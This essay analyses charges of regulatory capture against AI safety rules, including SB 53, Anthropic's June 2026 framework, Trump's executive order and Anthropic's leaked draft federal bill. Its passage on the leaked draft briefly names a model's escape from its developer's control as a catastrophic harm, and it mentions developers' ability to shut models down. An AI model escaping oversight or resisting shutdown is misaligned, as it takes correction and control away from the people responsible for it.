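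Suppose, for illustration, that the full set of duties costs $2 million a year. Without the exemption, a company with $100 million in revenue would pay 2% of its revenue. With the exemption, it pays nothing for most of the duties. A company at the threshold pays 0.4%, and Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, pays about 0.03%. Among the companies that pay, the burden is small, though still proportionally larger for those with less revenue.

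SB 53's revenue threshold also burdens a new lab less than SB 1047's threshold if the lab has spent heavily on training but sold little. Such a lab has only the lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million.

Amodei's other argument is weaker. He says that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them are its customers. But most start-ups that buy access to Claude, Anthropic's model, are not potential competitors, so Anthropic could want their business and still want few competitors.

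SB 53 offered Anthropic little advantage over other large developers. Anthropic already published a safety policy, so a law requiring everyone to do so would create little extra work for it, but OpenAI and Google had published similar policies too. If the law protected large developers as a group, it is also strange that Anthropic was the only major lab to back it, as Nolan reports.

The critic Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, makes nearly the opposite complaint to Sacks's. Lansing says Anthropic opposed the strong bill, SB 1047, and then endorsed the "far weaker" SB 53. Anthropic's position on SB 1047 was more conditional than that, but it did prefer a lighter law. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025) quotes Amodei as worrying that the earlier bill's tests were too rigid and would soon be out of date. Anthropic's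 support for SB 53 doesn't show that the law is strict enough to keep rivals out, as Sacks's charge requires, or too weak to protect the public, as Lansing's does.

### A power to block releases

Anthropic asked for much more in June 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026) describes a framework under which governments could stop the release of a model that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". Developers would have to test their models, accept independent evaluation, maintain security programmes and publish regular risk reports. Fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

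The framework would cover a model only if its training used more than 10^25 operations and its developer either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. According to The Next Web, the developers that meet these thresholds are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

Sacks repeated his charge in August. The argument began when the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that Amodei had imagined Anthropic as the last private company in the world (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Anthropic denied this. Amodei replied that whether regulation concentrates power "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. He pointed to exemptions based on revenue,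 training cost and model capability.

This time Sacks had a specific objection. He feared an agency like the DMV, the state offices that license American drivers, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. A queue really would hurt challengers more than established companies. Kahn cites a report that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion. If officials held up a new model for 60 days, Anthropic could go on selling its old ones, but a challenger whose only frontier model was held up would have nothing comparable to sell.

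The framework's spending test also reduces the room that SB 53 leaves for new labs. A challenger with no revenue would be covered once it spent $1 billion on research and development, which any company competing at the frontier might have to do. The power to block releases resembles the licensing power that Stigler thought incumbents found so useful, and officials could use it more readily against a newcomer than against a company that much of the government depends on.

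As The Next Web describes it, the framework lets governments stop dangerous models but doesn't say that every model must wait for permission. Whether every model would have to wait depends on how Congress wrote the law. Kahn answers Sacks that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. That is a good reply to the idea that all regulation ends competition, but it is less reassuring about a market with five firms.

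The rest of the industry doesn't seem to think Amodei's plan would benefit it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported in December that his proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic.

### An order that Ng could accept

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is the best test of whether critics of AI rules object to all of them. It tells the National Security Agency (NSA) to use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. They also work with the government to choose those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

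Trump had refused to sign a similar draft in May. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable differences in the later version, which cut the government's access period from 90 days to 30 and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult. According to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026), the Washington Post reported that calls from Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had persuaded Trump not to sign. Musk denied it, and Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards.

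Someone looking for regulatory capture could cite several facts about the signed order. The threshold is secret, so a new lab can't check for itself whether it is covered. Officials help decide which companies get early access. Neil Chilson, a policy analyst who generally opposes AI regulation, warned that gaps in the order could let the government pick winners and losers. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all appeared to support the order, according to TechRadar's *The Trump White House is ready to regulate AI* (2026).

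Ng (2026) opens his letter *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* by complaining of years of lobbying for AI laws "for regulatory capture or to suppress open source", but he calls the order "a reasonable compromise", though a close call. He still believed the general charge, but accepted this order because he thought the danger was real. Anthropic's Mythos model had become very good at finding software vulnerabilities, and defenders needed time to fix them. He also approved of the framework being voluntary.

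Ng's reaction is evidence against the claim that critics condemn every rule. The reason he changed his mind between 2023 and 2026 is less clear. The new order was voluntary, but it called for access to the model itself, whereas Biden's had called for a report. The threat had also grown, and different people were in charge. Ng thanked Sacks and Krishnan by name for making the order reasonable.

Sacks's position is harder to interpret. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* (2026) reports that he had worried about the May draft because voluntary reviews might become mandatory. The signed order carries the same risk, and Mowshowitz thinks that any serious lab will in practice have to take part. Sacks still defended the order, saying that 30 days would let labs comply without delaying releases and that he did not believe Trump would allow a licensing regime. He can reasonably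 object less to a voluntary scheme than to one with fines, but he did not give Anthropic's proposals similar benefit of the doubt.

### What the charge follows

It is not literally true that critics make the charge whatever a rule says. They largely did not make it against AB 3211, and Ng did not make it in June 2026 when he had the chance. The cases better fit a narrower claim, that critics tend to make the charge against rules meant to prevent catastrophes from frontier models, especially when Anthropic or AI safety groups support them.

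A rule's aim clearly matters to Ng, who contrasts the real threat from hacking with what he calls science-fiction narratives about human extinction. That is a reasonable basis for deciding whether a rule is worth the burden it imposes, but it doesn't help much in determining who profits from the rule. A law meant to prevent extinction can exempt small firms that a watermarking law with a more modest aim could shut out.

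Sacks seems to care most about who backs a rule. When he made the charge in October 2025, he cited a company's strategy but no clause of SB 53. A charge that depends on who supports a rule mostly tells listeners what they already know.

A rule's contents do sometimes prompt the charge, which is more useful when they do. Sacks's queue is one example. Another is the suggestion that AI companies need relief from antitrust law, which The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) says would let them form a cartel. Permission for competitors to coordinate is the kind of thing incumbents want and newcomers can't use, even if the companies would use it only to slow down together.

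These cases don't show how often AI bills draw the capture charge, because people remember them only because someone fought over them. Ball counted more than 600 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2024 alone, and most of them probably never drew the charge. To measure how selective critics are, a researcher would have to draw bills at random, have people judge which ones favour incumbents without seeing the public reaction, and only then look up which ones critics had accused.

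## How do people who fear capture answer, and what does the evidence show?

A critic of AI rules can concede that people use the word "capture" too freely and still think capture is likely. The argument draws on how often capture happens in other industries and on features of AI itself.

### Capture as a starting assumption

In a column that The Alpena News carried in September 2026, the conservative commentator Erick Erickson describes capture as an old habit of American business, in which a company that can't repeal a law takes control of the officials who enforce it. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks big business doesn't need to do that because it created the rules. On this view, people should presume that any AI rule serves the largest developers until someone shows otherwise.

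Scholars disagree about how common capture is, but even a critic who assumes a high rate needs a view on how much damage it does to judge whether a rule is worth passing. Suppose a rule has benefits of 100, costs of 60 and a 70% chance of capture. If capture reduces the rule's value by 50, the rule is worth 40 without capture and −10 with it, so on average it is worth 0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 10 = 5. If capture reduces its value by 60, the average falls to −2.

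The presumption should also cover inaction. If industry usually gets what it wants from government, a government that passes no rule may also be doing what industry wants.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that while working on SB 1047 he read public choice economics, the economic study of politics, to see whether the capture charge held up. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that the way critics apply the idea to AI makes basically no sense. His post, from early December 2026, appears in full in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He is not a neutral judge, and other parts of the post help the critics' case.

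### Rules that grow

One of those parts concerns what happens after a rule passes. Dean Ball's warning about regulators who look for more to regulate was one version of a broader worry that rules are easier to tighten than to repeal. Even a mild law creates definitions and a precedent that a stricter law can build on, and companies that have already paid to comply lose interest in repeal.

Amodei writes that Anthropic always presented SB 53 as a beginning, and that its passage allowed the company to pursue stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He also thinks Anthropic played a key part in passing the country's strongest law, in Illinois. Anyone who opposed SB 53 because they expected its backers to want more soon was right about that.

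But a law that gets stricter hasn't necessarily become more favourable to incumbents. It could demand more of the largest developers each year and still exempt everyone else. To argue that the ratchet leads to capture, a critic has to explain why the exemptions would erode, or how incumbents would gain control of the process. Legislators can make both less likely with expiry dates and with thresholds that only they can change. A ratchet can also keep a weak rule in place, if a federal law overrides stronger state laws and leaves no agency free to raise the standard.

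### Features of AI that invite capture

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in 2025 that AI is more prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. These features compound one another. Because the technology changes fast, legislators leave details to an agency, which has to keep asking companies what the details should be. The companies can choose which facts to share, and they can afford to meet with regulators more often than anyone else. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them.

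This is a good argument that capture is a danger, but a weaker one for having fewer rules, because the same advantages help companies weaken or defeat rules. Some of the features can also change. A government can hire its own testers, and a law that makes companies disclose their test results narrows the gap in knowledge. The industry is also divided, so legislators often hear large developers contradict each other, although this protects legislators only where the developers disagree.

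Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a complaint that is harder to answer. He says that advocates of AI safety rules have thought little about how capture could make the risk itself worse. A captured regulator could certify a dangerous model and reassure people who would otherwise have been careful. A licensing system could leave frontier AI in the hands of two or three firms that are close to the government, with few outsiders able to check their work. In these cases the public loses some of the safety the rule was meant to provide, as well as competition.

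Advocates can reply that leaving AI unregulated has dangers of its own, and that some of them do look for capture. In October 2026 they were among the harshest critics of a draft bill from Anthropic, the developer most sympathetic to their cause. The reply is fair, but they were reacting to a leak. Ngo's complaint amounts to a request that advocates look for capture before they endorse a rule.

### What researchers have found

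Research so far mostly examines how companies try to influence policy. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with AI policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The researchers asked what AI rules should achieve, what the companies wanted, and which channels of influence mattered most.

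| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which issues policymakers consider) | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture (influence through researchers) | 10 |
| Information management (controlling what policymakers learn) | 9 |
| Status (policymakers' deference to prestigious firms) | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, self-regulation in place of law, and attempts to move duties from developers of general-purpose models to the firms that deploy them. One pointed to industry efforts to raise the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

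Most of the experts also did not think American AI policy had already been captured. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it has been while the debates are still going on. They also question whether some charges of capture are sincere, particularly when a company makes a charge that suits its interests.

The table counts how many interviews raised each channel, not how much the channel changed any policy. The researchers had shown the experts a list of possible channels, so some may have named ones they would not have thought of unprompted. The experts also disagreed about what the public interest required, naming 14 different goals for AI rules between them. People who disagree about that can also disagree about whether a particular law was captured.

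For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 study led from Trinity College Dublin, Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms that enable capture, such as lobbying and the revolving door, and then read 100 news articles for examples. They used 25 articles to check the list and 75, all from Reuters, to count how often each mechanism appeared. They found 249 instances, or about two and a half per article. The most common groups of mechanisms were attempts to shape public debate and "elusion of law", which covers breaking or stretching antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The arguments that most often accompanied these were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake.

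The reporting that this study examined contains plenty of industry pressure against rules. But the number 249 is easy to misuse because it counts mechanisms such as lobbying, and a company can lobby without success or for a good rule. A firm that breaks copyright law has done something wrong, but it has captured a regulator only if its influence leads the regulator to let it off. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, which is hard to reconcile with their advice that policymakers treat it as an emergency.

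Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued in 2025 that capture can also take a subtler form, in which companies use "AI safety" work itself against oversight. For instance, a company might offer its own evaluations and voluntary standards as a reason for legislators to hold back. Yew and Judge explain how this can work, but not how often it happens. Their argument complicates the usual charge that companies exaggerate danger to get strict rules, because a company might equally advertise its safety work to avoid them.

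Amodei's December post gives an insider's account of capture by weak rules, though he doesn't call it that. He says Anthropic judged in 2024 that SB 1047 would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company was at least neutral, and every large company hated it. In 2025, he says, SB 53's author had to compromise on a stronger draft to get at least one large developer besides Anthropic to be neutral. If he is right, the largest developers together came close to holding a veto over California's safety laws. Calling the result capture would still require showing that the stronger versions were better for the public. Interviews and news articles are unlikely to reveal much about this bargaining. A researcher could learn more by comparing successive drafts of a bill with the changes each company asked for.

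### The antitrust exemption

Some charges of regulatory capture give a researcher or legislator much more to check than others. In September 2026, the conservative journalist Mollie Hemingway said that people pushing for AI rules wanted to "keep anybody else out for decades to come" (LaChance 2026, *Mollie Hemingway*). Her remark doesn't mention a specific provision, and it would apply equally well to any AI bill.

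Erickson's column, which The Patriot Post also carried, objected specifically to the antitrust relief that he said would let AI companies form a cartel. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit production. A developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so several developers might want to slow down together, but a court might find their agreement illegal. An exemption would remove that legal risk, but it might also let the same companies coordinate on prices or release dates.

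A joint slowdown may not make a good cartel, because developers outside the agreement could keep going and catch up. The members would profit for long only if something else held outsiders back, such as a licence they couldn't get. Erickson's charge is therefore strongest against an exemption that comes with strict entry rules. Legislators could also answer much of the charge by limiting the exemption to named safety measures, requiring every agreement to be published, forbidding any discussion of prices or customers, and setting an expiry date.

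Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wanted regulation but objected to leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI. His complaint is about who writes the rules, which people can usually check. A month later, they could check who had written a whole bill.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The government could not block a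 model likely to enable a cyberattack that cost $900 million and injured 40 people.

Even above those thresholds, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to order a halt, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check the developers' models and report any imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would also preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

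Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's sets no standards for them and lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The rule on fees would not prevent this. For example, an evaluator that earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for four more years would risk losing $8 million by writing a harsh report, even though no single fee depends on the result.

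Hashim's other objections concern enforcement. The court would not defer to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to consider how a block might harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft would not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Both bills would preempt state laws such as SB 53, but only Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so strengthening the rules would take another act of Congress. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and the risks of automated AI research.

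Zvi Mowshowitz, who usually answers capture charges, made a similar accusation against Anthropic over its draft bill. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he argued that when a model might cause irreversible harm, the government should take it down first and argue in court afterwards. He took the danger of officials abusing such a power seriously, but thought Anthropic's choice looked like a decision "to prioritize their business interests" over its safety concerns.

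Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered in a post Mowshowitz reproduces that the draft only put the company's June framework into legislative language, for a few congressional offices that wanted to see it. He said the risk thresholds came from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them. He defended court review because the power to halt a model is substantial and officials might abuse it, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also promised new wording on preemption to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down.

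Amodei conceded more in December. He wrote that Anthropic should not have made the text look like a complete bill, and that its preemption was too broad. He said he had not read it because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. He now wants federal law to serve mainly as a minimum that states can exceed, and evaluators to work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. The timing matters because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and may pass an AI law (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

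Amodei defended using the courts. In his experience, an agency with unlimited power to block releases often becomes lax because nobody forces it to follow a rigorous process, while an agency that has to justify itself to a court becomes stricter. He admits that his position looks self-serving. His argument has some force, and it also applies to Stigler's kind of capture, since officials who must prove their case in court would find it harder to hold up a newcomer as a favour to an incumbent. But while it supports requiring agencies to give reasons, it doesn't explain why the court should hear only about the harms of blocking, or why the government couldn't impose a short halt while the case is heard.

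### Questions for a specific charge

Someone who alleges capture should be able to say which provision is the problem, which firms gain from it, by what route, compared with what alternative, and what change would remove the problem. Critics of the leaked draft can answer all five:

| Provision | Who gains, and how | Compared with | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators certify themselves and developers pay them | Covered developers get easier audits | FRONTIER Act's standards and licences | License evaluators, and have the government assign them |
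| Commerce must win in court before any block | Covered developers can keep selling a risky model for longer | A temporary halt, then a hearing | Allow short emergency halts, and make the court weigh the harm of not blocking |
| States cannot suspend a model or set stricter rules in preempted areas | Covered developers escape stronger state laws | Existing state powers | Make federal law a minimum |

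Compared with no federal safety law, the draft adds outside evaluation and a formal way to block a model. But its critics compare it with the FRONTIER Act and existing state powers, and it is weaker than those in the areas they name.

In all three rows, every covered developer gains, including Anthropic's largest rivals, and nothing in the list makes it harder for a small firm to enter the market. This is a charge of corrosive capture, close to the opposite of David Sacks's charge against the company. The evidence is much better than his, because Anthropic wrote the text and anyone can read it. But it isn't proof, since Congress has not passed the draft, so it was at most an attempt at capture. The text alone also can't show whether Anthropic wanted to protect its revenue or feared a hostile administration, as Hashim also suggests. Anthropic's next proposal will be better evidence of motive,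 because the company now knows which clauses its critics want changed.
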